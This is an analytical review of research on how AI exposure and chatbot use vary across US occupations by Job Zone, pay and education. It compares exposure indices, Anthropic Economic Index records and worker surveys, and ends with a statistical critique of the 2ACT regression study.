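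On this measure, exposure falls as pay rises. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), which compares the main measures, reports a correlation of −0.56 between an occupation's probability of automation and its pay. The results differ from the 2023 scores partly because Frey and Osborne asked about whole occupations and any technology likely to arrive within a couple of decades, so physical work could count as automatable. They also assumed that creativity and social intelligence would be hard to automate, which lowered the scores of many well-paid jobs. Language models have since weakened that assumption.

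Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, estimated exposure from patents instead of expert judgment. He extracted verb-noun pairs from patent titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and measured how often the same pairs appear in descriptions of an occupation's tasks. He did this separately for three technologies and found that low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software, and high-wage jobs to AI.

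In Webb's scores, the answer depends heavily on the technology. His software score is highest for mid-skill jobs, where the routine account of computers predicts a dip. Webb also estimated that AI would narrow the gap between high and low earners, without affecting the top 1%, if it replaced workers the way robots and software had.

The AI patents he used predate modern chatbots and cover many industrial systems. Scores are higher on average for well-paid work, but the highest-scoring occupations include water treatment plant operators, who were in mid-skill Zone 3 until O*NET's recent revisions, as well as physicists and marine engineers.

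Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans scored abilities rather than tasks. They asked people recruited online how closely AI applications, such as image recognition, relate to abilities that jobs require, such as inductive reasoning. Of the measures that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared, theirs has the strongest positive correlation with pay, at 0.54. Nearly every job that requires a lot of education involves reasoning and comprehension, so this method rates those jobs as exposed even if no AI product can do the work itself.

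### The disagreement over clerical work

Clerical work makes it hardest to give a single answer about the middle. Clerks are in the middle by pay and on ISCO-08 but are spread over Zones 2 and 3. In the 2023 beta scores, the most exposed broad groups include business and finance, computing and education. In the International Labour Organization's 2025 index (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, *Generative AI and jobs*), clerical work is the most exposed.

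The ILO says the index covers nearly 30,000 tasks and combines AI ratings with expert checks. In a summary for a European Union website, Párraga Pérez (2025) reports that about a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest category. A staff-union blog at the EUI, a university in Florence, quotes scores of 0.54 for administrative and executive secretaries, 0.55 for economists and 0.36 for lawyers. So even on this index, a few professional jobs score as high as some clerical ones.

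The rankings differ mainly because Gmyrek and colleagues scored how far AI could automate a task, whereas Eloundou and colleagues asked whether it could speed up the person doing it. A lawyer who drafts a contract twice as fast still has to decide what it should say, but a clerk who copies figures from forms into a database may have little left to do once software reads the forms.

The 2023 team's data support this explanation. Besides assigning the E labels, the team rated how much of each task AI could complete by itself, from none to all. Researchers at the Penn Wharton Budget Model used these ratings in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*. Office and administrative support had the largest share of work exposed to automation, at 75.5%. Business and finance followed with 68.4%, while computing had 62.6% and legal work 47.5%.

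But the same researchers found that exposure peaks between the 80th and 90th percentiles of pay. Clerical work can be the most exposed kind of work even though middle-wage jobs as a whole are not, because clerks share the middle of the pay scale with people who work mainly with their hands. Production work scored 14.4% and construction 8.9%. A simple average of clerical, production and construction work is about 33%, less than half the clerical figure.

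Clerical work also scores high on a measure based on startup funding. For *Follow the money*, Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2024) asked a language model whether the products of almost 1,000 AI startups could replace essential tasks in each O*NET occupation. All the startups had funding from Y Combinator, a well-known investor in young companies. General office clerks had the highest score.

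Database administrators scored about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05, although the two jobs have nearly identical scores on Felten and his co-authors' measure. Among the jobs that rank highest on that measure, more startups target those that need less preparation, and most Zone 5 jobs score low. Fenoaltea and colleagues suggest that mistakes in court or in an operating theatre are too serious for startups to target those jobs. But one investor's choices are a narrow sample, and a funded product may never work.

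In the most recent ratings, by contrast, office and administrative support was among the occupation groups whose scores fell furthest below GPT-4's 2023 ratings. Mouchel and colleagues produced these ratings in 2026 by having seven language models re-rate O*NET's tasks. The comparison uses a version of their index fitted to records of Claude use, which lowers scores for tasks that people seldom bring to Claude. Clerks whose employers use other software could therefore look less exposed than they are.

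| Measure | What it captures | Where exposure is highest | Correlation with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Chance that computers could take over the whole occupation | Low-paid jobs | −0.56 |
| Webb, AI patents | Overlap between patents and task descriptions | High-paid jobs | 0.27 |
| Felten and co-authors | Overlap between AI applications and human abilities | High-paid jobs | 0.54 |
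| Eloundou and colleagues, beta | Whether AI could halve the time a task takes | Zone 4 | 0.42 |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | How far AI could automate each task | Clerical jobs | 0.28 (2023 version) |
| Fenoaltea and colleagues | How many startups target essential tasks | Office clerks | Not calculated |

### Where the scores break down

Most of these scores treat the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could affect as if it were a share of working time. Eloundou and colleagues give every task in an occupation the same weight, or give double weight to the tasks that O*NET calls "core". They acknowledge that this produces odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. If AI could speed up four of a barber's ten tasks, such as ordering supplies and keeping customer records, and those four took up 5% of the day, alpha would be 0.40 when weighted by task and 0.05 when weighted by time.

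Mouchel and colleagues weight tasks by estimated time and base each task's label on whichever part takes longest. These and other revisions reversed the order of two Zone 3 occupations. Court reporters, who transcribe court proceedings, fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The average of the two changed less, from 0.75 to 0.54. The effect of the time weights can't be separated from that of the other changes. Still, scores for individual mid-skill jobs are much less stable than the upward slope across zones.

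The half credit for tasks that need extra software is also arbitrary. Using GPT-4's 2023 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues found that 5.5 million US workers were in occupations scoring above 0.5 if these tasks got no credit, 36.2 million if they got half credit and 74.1 million if they got full credit. No evidence about AI can settle which is right, since the choice depends on how much weight to give to software that nobody has built. A similar choice partly explains why the Penn Wharton researchers estimated that AI could affect 40% of GDP, twice the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure from the same ratings. They included tasks of which AI could do between 50% and 90%, which he excluded.

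The labels depend on who assigns them. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 66% of the ratings behind beta, and their alpha ratings had a correlation of 0.22. When Eloundou and colleagues slightly changed the wording of GPT-4's instructions, the average occupation's score fell from 0.33 to 0.26. The human raters did not come from a wide range of occupations, and they often rated a general activity without knowing which occupation it belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to casino cashiers who cash cheques in person and to online merchants who email confirmations.

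Physical work scores low largely because of how the ratings were set up. Under the 2023 instructions, the AI had no body and no tools beyond a laptop, and raters had to label tasks that require a lot of face-to-face contact E0. As a result, 34 occupations have no exposed tasks at all, including dishwashers, motorcycle mechanics and power-line installers. The scores are reasonable evidence that chatbots offer little help in Zone 1, but they can't be used to test a version of the U claim that includes robots.

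Fenoaltea and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to account for robots by repeating their exercise with robotics startups. Many physical, lower-skill jobs that had scored low for AI scored high for robots, which would raise the low-preparation end of the curve. But jobs that scored high for AI also tended to score high for robots, so adding robots might raise exposure at every level of preparation instead of producing a U shape.

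The scores also rest on dated assumptions about AI. The 2023 instructions described a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year, so summarising a longer document counted as E2. Ordinary chatbots now do this easily. If every E2 task had since become E1, beta would equal zeta, and the averages for Zones 3, 4 and 5 would be 0.41, 0.71 and 0.63. The gap between Zones 3 and 4 would grow from 0.21 to 0.30, but the order of the zones would stay the same.

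The order could change if AI learned to do tasks that raters had labelled E0. One candidate is live conversation, which makes up much of the work of customer service representatives and bank tellers in Zone 2. So far, updating the assumptions has raised some scores and lowered others. The models Mouchel and colleagues used mostly labelled more tasks E1 than GPT-4 had. But they labelled only 12% to 24% of tasks E2 or E3, compared with GPT-4's 41%, because they were less likely to count software that does not exist.

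The scores are also limited because they all describe work as people do it now. Companies often reorganise work around a new technology, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, and some tasks may then disappear without AI doing them. For instance, if customers start to enter their own orders, a clerk's low score for taking orders over the phone will not help predict the clerk's future.

The scores also don't show whether workers gain or lose, which depends on demand and on the tasks that remain. Researchers have to assume an answer, and their assumptions differ. In his forecast, Webb treats exposure to AI as a sign that machines will replace workers. Frank Fossen and Alina Sorgner read Felten and his co-authors' score as a measure of how much AI could help workers. In a study of South Korea, Baek and Lee found that occupations with higher scores on that measure had higher employment,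 but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for other factors.

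## Which preparation levels use AI: conversation records and surveys

The main evidence for the hump claim, that AI use rises to Zone 4 and falls in Zone 5, comes from chatbot records and worker surveys. The rise is well supported, but the fall comes mostly from a table that compares each zone's use with its share of occupations. When use is compared with each zone's share of workers instead, Zone 5 is almost as high as Zone 4, while Zone 3 stays a little below average.

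### From a conversation to a Job Zone

The hump first appeared in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In the first report, Handa and colleagues did not know the users' occupations, so they inferred them from the conversations.

The Job Zone figures come from a sample of a million conversations from 16 to 23 December 2024. A small Claude model classified each one by whether it could "possibly involve an occupational task", and those that could not were discarded.

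Claude then matched each remaining conversation to a single O\*NET task. The full task list was too long for Claude to read at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged it as a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower groups below them and the tasks at the bottom. Claude chose the best group at each level until it reached a task.

Next, they dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five users, to protect privacy and reduce noise. They split the conversations for a shared task equally among the occupations that had it. They then added up the shares of the occupations in each Job Zone to get that zone's share of use.

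Suppose 600 conversations match a task that O\*NET lists for two occupations in Zone 4 and one in Zone 3. Dividing them equally gives each occupation 200 conversations, so Zone 4 gets 400 and Zone 3 gets 200, even if all 600 came from people in the Zone 3 occupation.

To test the matching, the team read 150 conversations. They accepted 95% of the model's choices at the top of the tree and 86% at the bottom, so about one task match in seven was wrong. Users had sent feedback on these conversations, so they may not be typical. Allowing up to three tasks per conversation or counting users instead of conversations gave similar results.

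A second method grouped similar conversations before matching them to tasks. Its results correlated with the first method's at 0.95 or higher for broad occupation groups, but at 0.70 for single occupations and only 0.47 for single tasks. Random errors should largely cancel out in totals as broad as Job Zones, but errors that consistently favour one kind of occupation will not.

### A third of occupations, a tenth of workers

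Handa and colleagues calculated a representation ratio by dividing each zone's share of use by its share of a baseline. A ratio above 1 means that a zone has more use than expected for its size. The table below gives their figures, followed by a recalculation using the worker counts for each zone from Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 exposure study.

| Job Zone | Share of use | Share of occupations (original baseline) | Original ratio | Workers, millions | Share of workers | Ratio using workers |
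|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23% | 0.57% | 0.40 | 13.1 | 6.5% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 9.40% | 12.06% | 0.78 | 74.0 | 36.5% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 16.50% | 17.63% | 0.94 | 37.9 | 18.7% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 54.45% | 36.33% | 1.50 | 56.8 | 28.0% | 1.95 |
| 5 | 19.43% | 33.41% | 0.58 | 21.2 | 10.4% | 1.86 |

Handa and colleagues describe the baseline as the percentage of occupations in each zone, although they use shares of workers to compare broad occupation groups. Counting occupations gives a job with 5,000 workers the same weight as one with three million. This matters most in Zone 5, which has many small occupations, partly because O\*NET lists university teachers separately by subject. Zone 5 has a third of the occupations in the baseline but only about a tenth of workers.

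The baseline also looks wrong for Zone 1. O\*NET has survey data for 912 occupations, and 0.57% of 912 is about five. Those five would need to average 2.6 million workers each to employ the 13.1 million people in Zone 1, about 15 times the average for a US occupation. Perhaps the baseline includes only occupations with some recorded Claude use, which would leave out many manual jobs and make the ratios in Zones 1 and 2 look too high.

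With workers as the baseline, AI use rises steeply from Zone 1 to Zone 4 and then barely falls. The Zone 2 ratio drops from 0.78 to 0.26, so use per worker is about 7.5 times as high in Zone 4 as in Zone 2, compared with a ratio about twice as high in the original table. The hump claim is mostly right about the rise but has little support for the fall. The U claim, if it is about use, fits the data poorly on both baselines because use is lowest in Zone 1.

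The worker counts add up to 203 million, but the United States had only about 160 million jobs. The most likely reason is double counting. O\*NET splits some federal occupations into finer ones. For example, it lists critical care nurses separately from registered nurses, while federal job counts give one figure for both. If each finer occupation was assigned the whole figure, the same nurses were counted more than once. The totals alone don't show whether this happened.

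Whatever its cause, the surplus of 43 million is unlikely to restore the steep drop from Zone 4 to Zone 5. Zone 5 would trail Zone 4 by as much as it did in the original table only if about 34 million of the surplus were in Zone 4. If instead Zone 4's count is right and Zone 5's is more than about 5% too high, use per worker is highest in Zone 5.

Zone 3's ratio is less certain. It falls to 0.70 if the whole surplus is in other zones and rises to 1 if about 11.5 million of it is in Zone 3. Middle-preparation occupations therefore probably have somewhat less AI use than their size would suggest, but far more than Zone 2.

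### How much of the peak is programming

Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the AI use in Handa and colleagues' data but employ about 4% of US workers. Many of these jobs, including software developer, are in Zone 4.

Much of the peak in Zone 4 comes from computing work. If all computing use and all computing workers were in Zone 4, removing both would leave worker-based ratios of about 0.4 in Zone 2, 1.35 in Zone 3, 1.1 in Zone 4 and 2.8 in Zone 5. The peak would move to Zone 5, and Zone 3 would overtake Zone 4. The true change must be smaller, because some computing jobs are in other zones. For example, O\*NET listed web developers in Zone 3 in 2025.

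Claude's users may also do more programming than other chatbots' users. Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, according to National Review. The gap is partly due to definitions, since Handa and colleagues counted all computing tasks and first removed conversations unrelated to any occupation. But ChatGPT has many more users than Claude, so a Job Zone table based on ChatGPT's records might look quite different.

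The pattern is flatter in data from Microsoft's chatbot. *Working with AI* (2025) examined 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024 and scored each occupation by how much of its work people successfully did with AI. With occupations weighted by employment, the score had a correlation of only 0.13 with pay, so pay explains less than 2% of the variation. The score measures how widely AI applies to an occupation's activities, while the Index measures how many conversations involve those activities, so a few popular tasks can dominate the Index without having much effect on the Copilot score.

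In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared task figures from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot with their own survey of American workers. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. That is low for measures of the same thing, so no single company's records can settle which preparation levels use AI most.

### Wages and education in later reports

In the first edition of the Index, use peaked in the upper quarter of the pay scale. With their second matching method, Handa and colleagues found the highest use among occupations with median pay between $50,000 and $125,000. That range includes both the typical Zone 3 occupation and database administrators in Zone 4, so the pay figures do not show precisely which preparation level has the highest use. Later editions describe use by pay, education and occupation group.

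*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the January 2026 edition, estimated the years of schooling each task requires. It used a model trained on the average education of workers in each occupation to predict this from the task's wording. Legal secretaries typically have 12 years of education, but the model predicted 17.7 years for one of their tasks, searching for laws and court decisions relevant to a case, because it resembles the work of lawyers and paralegals.

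The average task in the US economy needed 13.2 years on this measure, and the average task that appeared in Claude's records needed 14.4. This fits the rise in use across Job Zones. But a mix of high school and graduate-level tasks could also average 14.4 years, slightly more than an associate's degree, so the average does not show that use is concentrated in the middle. The calculation also leaves out how often people bring each task to Claude, so a task with 20 conversations can count as much as one with 20,000.

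In the next edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) valued each task at the average hourly wage of the American workers who do it. The average for Claude's chat users fell from $49.30 in November 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026, still well above the average US wage. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to more simple questions, such as sports results and the weather, and to programmers moving from the chat product to other Anthropic products, so it may not mean that AI was reaching lower-paid workers. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total over the same period.

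The mix of conversations also depends on when researchers take their sample. Anthropic's June 2026 report found that personal use rises from around 35% on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends, and that tax requests were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Work done on nights and weekends is also skewed towards better-paid occupations. The first Job Zone table used a single week just before Christmas, when offices and universities were winding down, and no figures by zone are available for other weeks.

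Counting conversations may also understate AI use in well-paid work, because a request for a recipe and a long session spent building an app each count as one conversation. In the same report, a typical conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computing as one about tasks from the worst-paid third.

### Whose occupation is it?

People who ask Claude to fix a program may not be programmers. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of the sessions involved management tasks. These managers mostly used Claude for other tasks, which the Index credits to other occupations. The sample doesn't represent all Claude users because it excluded infrequent ones. Still, the large gap suggests that a table of tasks by Job Zone is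 a poor guide to the Job Zones of the people who use AI.

OpenAI has also found that people use ChatGPT to attempt work that belongs to other occupations, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*. A bookkeeper who writes a small program to sort invoices would add to the use recorded for Zone 4, despite having a middle-wage job.

Bick and colleagues point to a more systematic problem. Many O\*NET tasks combine an activity with a purpose, such as writing a report on a patient's treatment. A model that classifies a conversation can usually identify the activity but not the user's occupation, so it tends to choose a task with a generic name. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified under "Edit written materials or documents", but O\*NET lists that task for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers, and most people who edit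 work in other occupations.

This error probably shifts use towards Zone 4. If a payroll clerk asks for help wording an email, the conversation may be counted as use by editors, who usually need a bachelor's degree. The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the three companies' records, but only 22% in the survey by Bick and colleagues, which asked workers for their occupations first. Employment studies, including the payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, have used occupation figures derived from chat records, so the error can carry over into them.

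Students create a similar problem in Zone 5, which includes most university teachers. A student who asks for an explanation of a chemistry problem can be recorded as doing a chemistry professor's work. In November 2025, coursework made up 19% of conversations on Claude's chat product, and tasks from education and library occupations made up 16%. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, education and library tasks made up 4%. The effect on the first Job Zone table was probably smaller, because Handa and colleagues estimated that coursework made up 5–10% of their sample.

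### What workers report

Surveys avoid this problem by asking people what their job is. Bick and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each person typed in a job title and then saw the ten tasks that O\*NET rates as most important for that occupation. They ticked the tasks they do, 4.7 on average, and said which of those AI regularly helps with. The respondents came from a paid online panel, and the economists weighted the answers to match the US workforce.

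By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the same economists. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts the share at 40.5% for August 2026, so use at work may have stopped rising, at least for a while.

Rates were highest in computing and professional occupations and lowest in manual and face-to-face work. The table shows some of the occupations where use differed most from what exposure would predict. Bick and colleagues calculated the predictions by fitting a line through all occupations, using the 2023 exposure score that gives full credit to tasks needing extra software.

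| Occupation | Job Zone | Workers who use AI | Predicted from exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists | 2 | 8% | 54% |
| Bank tellers | 2 | 18% | 52% |
| Customer service representatives | 2 | 30% | 61% |
| Industrial electronics repairers | 3 | 73% | 34% |
| Network and systems administrators | 4 | 82% | 57% |
| Chief executives | 5 | 80% | 52% |
| Computer research scientists | 5 | 87% | 55% |

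The low figures for clerical work matter because these jobs are in the middle by pay. Tellers and receptionists score about as high as chief executives on exposure to AI, but far fewer of them use it. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technical skills or less reason to experiment, and that standard procedures and rules on confidential data may keep them from using AI. Chief executives and repairers have more freedom to decide how they work. The survey does not test these explanations directly.

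AI use varies widely among occupations in O\*NET's Zone 3. Industrial electronics repairers rank near the top for AI use at work, while only 10% of licensed practical nurses and 11% of general maintenance and repair workers use it. Some of the extreme figures may be due to chance, since the researchers included any occupation with at least 20 respondents. With 20 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The low clerical figures are more convincing because the same gap appears in several related jobs.

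Occupation is also a weak predictor of whether someone uses AI. Differences between occupations explain less than 20% of the variation in AI use among individual workers. In about 40% of occupations, between a fifth and a half of workers use it. So even if the figure for Zone 4 is high, many people in Zone 4 never use AI at work.

### Use by education and pay

Other surveys find a clear divide by education. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling firm Ipsos, 80% of college graduates used AI at work at least occasionally, while half of workers without a degree who earned less than $50,000 never used it. Among white-collar workers, 54% used it at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers.

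South Korea has a similar divide. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that 51.8% of Korean workers had used generative AI for work, and that workers with a four-year degree were significantly more likely to have used it in the past week than those with a high school education or less.

These comparisons support the rise from the lower zones to Zone 4, but they cannot test the rest of the hump claim. Comparing graduates with everyone else groups accountants with surgeons and electricians with dishwashers, so it cannot show a fall in Zone 5 or what happens in the middle. Testing the whole claim would take at least four groups, with vocational certificates and associate's degrees separate from high school diplomas, and graduate degrees separate from bachelor's degrees.

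The surveys also suggest a smaller gap in AI use between more and less prepared workers than the conversation records do. White-collar workers were about 2.6 times as likely as blue-collar workers to use AI every month, whereas Claude's records imply about 7.5 times as much use per worker in Zone 4 as in Zone 2. These groups are not the same, but much of the difference probably arises because surveys count users and the records count conversations. A survey counts someone who uses AI once a month the same as someone who uses it all day, while chat records might contain one conversation from the first person and hundreds from the second.

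Heavy users seem to get most of the benefit. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly. The 9% of workers who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Time savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority.

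Anthropic's January 2026 report supports the same conclusion, using Claude's own estimates of how long tasks take. Claude sped up tasks by a factor of nine when understanding the prompt took a high school education, and by a factor of twelve when it took a college degree. It failed slightly more often on the harder tasks, but the extra speed more than made up for this. These factors probably overstate the speedup across all work at either level, because people choose which tasks to bring to Claude.

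### What the records leave out

The rule that removes rare tasks leaves out some AI use in Zone 1. If all million conversations in the first sample had passed the screening, Zone 1's 0.23% would be 2,300 conversations. If another 2,000 had been spread evenly over 200 Zone 1 tasks, each task would have had ten, and the rule would have removed them all. The same 2,000 conversations would have counted in full if they had been about popular computing tasks. The missing use is too small to turn the rise into a U, but a task with no recorded use may still have had some.

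Counting how many of an occupation's tasks appear in the records can be just as misleading. By the January 2026 report, 49% of occupations had recorded use for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in the first edition. Claude covered only two of data entry keyers' nine tasks, but one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of their time. After the researchers adjusted for task time and Claude's success rate, data entry ranked among the occupations with the most work that Claude could do. The same adjustment lowered the figure for microbiologists, because Claude covered half of their tasks but not their time-consuming laboratory work.

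The Job Zone table leaves out AI use through business software, its most important omission for mid-skill jobs. In November 2025, office and administrative tasks made up 15% of the requests that companies' own programs sent to Claude, compared with 8% of chat conversations. Common examples were sorting emails, processing invoices and scheduling appointments. A Job Zone table based on business requests might therefore show more use in Zones 2 and 3, though computing tasks made up about half of those requests.

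Surveys of workers can miss the same activity. Bick and colleagues count only AI use that people are aware of, so a clerk who doesn't know that their billing software uses a language model may answer no. AI use in customer service is even harder to survey, because if a company's software answers a customer directly, there is no representative to report it. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that automated handling of payment and billing problems was common among business requests, while only 30% of customer service representatives in the survey said they used AI.

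## Whether automation falls on the less prepared jobs: the 2ACT study

The slope claim is that the automation-type share of AI use falls as job preparation rises. Testing it requires knowing whether people hand their work over to AI or stay involved in it, which a count of conversations does not show. The main study of this is 2ACT, short for "AI-Accentuated Career Transitions", in which Mullens and Shen say they validated the missing middle hypothesis. They built their measures from Anthropic's records, so their results depend on how Anthropic sorts conversations.

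### Five types of use

Handa and colleagues had a Claude model assign each conversation to one of five types. They count two of these as automation and three as augmentation.

| Type | Group | What the person does | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over the task with little interaction | Writing, business emails, schoolwork |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Reports results back, such as error messages, until the task is done | Almost all coding and debugging |
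| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines the output together with Claude | Web pages, CVs, professional writing |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for explanations | General education |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks Claude to check or improve existing work | Almost all translation |

The team read 150 conversations and agreed with the model's choice of category in 90.7% of them. The grouping of those categories into automation and augmentation is more open to dispute than the model's choices. In a feedback loop, the person runs the program, sees it fail and reports the error, which could also count as working together. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) counts feedback loops as augmentation and puts augmentation at 78.7% of the interactions it analyses. Feedback loops make up 32.5 percentage points of that, so under Anthropic's grouping augmentation would fall to 46.2% and most of the interactions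 would be automation.

The type shares are also unreliable for tasks that people seldom bring to Claude. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures for individual tasks. For one task, explaining traffic and crossing rules, 65.5% of use is directive and 34.5% is "filtered", meaning no type was recorded. Those percentages would fit a sample of only 29 conversations, 19 of them directive. Depending on the types of the filtered conversations, the true automation-type share could be anywhere from 66% to 100%. Small samples are probably most common in the lowest zones, where people use Claude least.

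### How the study works

Mullens and Shen studied 545 occupations, a little over half of those in O\*NET. For each occupation and type of use, they averaged the type's share across the occupation's tasks, giving more weight to tasks that O\*NET rates as important. They did not weight tasks by number of conversations, so a task with 29 conversations counts as much as an equally important one with thousands.

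The 2ACT study adds a sixth measure to Anthropic's five types, "thinking fraction", which it describes as the depth of the user's cognitive engagement. The closest thing in Anthropic's reports is how often people turn on extended thinking, a setting that makes Claude reason for longer before it answers. If that is the source, the measure reflects Claude's reasoning rather than the user's engagement.

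The study also uses O\*NET's ratings of how important 120 kinds of knowledge, skill and ability are to each occupation. Mullens and Shen condensed these into nine components, such as one that contrasts analytical skills with hands-on ones. They multiplied each component by each usage measure to test whether a type of AI use matters more in occupations with particular skills. The nine components, six usage measures and 54 combinations made 69 possible predictors. LASSO, a selection method that drops predictors that add little, kept 36.

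Their main tool was an ordered logistic regression, which suits ranked outcomes. It treats each occupation as having a hidden preparation score, with four cut-offs separating the five Job Zones. The score is the sum of the predictors, each multiplied by a coefficient. The fitted coefficients and cut-offs are the ones that make the occupations' actual zones most probable. A positive coefficient means that, among occupations alike on everything else in the model, those with more of that predictor tend to be in higher zones.

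### What the regression found

The last column of the table converts each coefficient into a probability. For an occupation with average skills and a 50% chance of being in Zone 4 or 5, it shows what that chance becomes after a ten-point rise in the share of each type of use.

| Usage measure | Coefficient | p-value | Chance of Zone 4 or 5 after a ten-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | −2.58 | 0.01 | 44% |
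| Feedback loop | −15.23 | 0.01 | 18% |
| Task iteration | 2.19 | 0.06 | 55% |
| Thinking fraction | 10.29 | 0.09 | 74% |

The signs match the slope claim, since both automation types are associated with lower zones and task iteration with higher ones. But the evidence is weaker for augmentation than for automation, because neither task iteration nor thinking fraction is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Mullens and Shen call the support for their augmentation hypothesis partial, though their abstract omits this qualification.

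The feedback loop coefficient looks very large partly because of its units. Its standard error is six times that of directive use, which suggests that the share of feedback loops varies much less between occupations. A one-point rise is more realistic than a ten-point one, and it lowers the odds of being in a higher zone by between 3% and 24%.

Four combinations of skills and AI use also had p-values below 0.05:

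| Combination | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Task iteration × analytical skills | 1.10 | below 0.001 |
| Directive × engineering and physical science knowledge | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| Directive × resource management skills | −1.41 | 0.02 |
| Validation × natural and health science knowledge | 8.10 | 0.03 |

In these results, the link between automation and less prepared jobs depends on an occupation's engineering knowledge. The coefficient of −2.58 for directive use applies to an occupation with average engineering knowledge. Each additional point of engineering knowledge adds 1.03 to the coefficient, so it is about zero at 2.5 points above average, and above that, more directive use goes with a higher zone. Mullens and Shen suggest that engineers who delegate routine work have more time for design and analysis.

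All of these p-values are probably too low. Mullens and Shen used the same 545 occupations to choose the predictors and to test them, which favours predictors that fit those occupations by chance. Even if none of the 54 combinations mattered, about three would pass the 5% test on average.

### Why it cannot find a hollow middle

The model gives each predictor a single slope, so the predicted zone can only rise or only fall as a type of use becomes more common. Suppose directive use made up 20% of AI use in Zones 1 and 5, 30% in Zones 2 and 4, and 40% in Zone 3, with equal numbers of occupations in each. Automation would be concentrated in the middle, but the slope would be about zero, and the study would report no relationship.

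Mullens and Shen checked whether one slope fits all four cut-offs and found no significant departure. A strong peak or dip around Zone 3 would tend to produce one, because the slope would change sign between the lower and upper cut-offs. The check is therefore some evidence against the idea that automation-type use bunches in the middle, and the study can support only the claim about the slope.

The regression tests even the slope claim only indirectly, because the claim is about the average share of automation-type use in each zone, while the regression compares occupations with similar skills. Mullens and Shen also chart the plain averages by zone, which would be a more direct test, but they say only that the patterns vary across zones and base their conclusions on the regression. The averages need no assumption about shape, so they would show a peak or dip at Zone 3, although the Zone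 1 average would rest on few occupations.

### A Job Zone is not a career

The 2ACT data do not follow workers as they change jobs. Each row is an occupation, and O\*NET's analysts assigned its zone. Mullens and Shen nevertheless interpret their results as evidence about promotion. They call the combination of task iteration and analytical skills a "skill bridge" that helps workers move up, and the combination of directive use and resource management skills a "career barrier".

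The label is also unlikely to be a result of AI use, since many of the zones predate ChatGPT. Even if lawyers' work has more task iteration than paralegals' work, a paralegal who revises drafts with Claude is not necessarily more likely to become a lawyer, because that still requires a law degree.

Mullens and Shen acknowledge that data from a single point in time cannot establish cause and that occupation averages hide differences between workers. They also note that O\*NET's ratings are self-reported, that rare kinds of AI use may be misclassified, and that declining occupations may be missing from the data. Yet they advise workers, colleges and employers on which types of AI use to encourage. To support this advice, a study would have to follow individual workers over several years and record how they used AI and which jobs they moved into.

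### Feedback loops and programmers

The strongest-looking result, on feedback loops, doesn't fit well with what feedback loops are. Mullens and Shen connect them with routine service jobs in which software restricts what workers can do, but Handa and colleagues found that the vast majority were coding and debugging. Many programming jobs are in Zone 4, and low-preparation jobs such as dishwashing involve no debugging.

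The coefficient could be negative anyway, because the regression holds skills constant. Software developers have analytical skills comparable to those of many scientists and university teachers, but they usually need a bachelor's degree rather than a doctorate. Among highly analytical occupations, more debugging may therefore go with a lower zone only because computing jobs need less education. If so, the coefficient reflects a difference between Zones 4 and 5 and is not evidence about jobs at the bottom. This is a conjecture, but it could easily be tested by repeating the analysis without computing occupations.

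### The fit table does not add up

Mullens and Shen argue that types of AI use contain information about occupations that skill ratings miss. To show this, they compared a model that uses only the skill components with one that adds AI use. The log-likelihood measures how probable the actual zones are under a model, and values closer to zero are better. McFadden's pseudo R-squared rescales it so that 0 means the model predicts no better than the number of occupations in each zone alone, and 1 means perfect prediction.

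| | Skills only | With AI use added |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −408.68 | −401.29 |
| AIC | 855.36 | 840.58 |
| BIC | 937.08 | 922.30 |
| Pseudo R-squared, as published | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Pseudo R-squared, recalculated | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Number of parameters, worked out from AIC and BIC | 19 | 19 |

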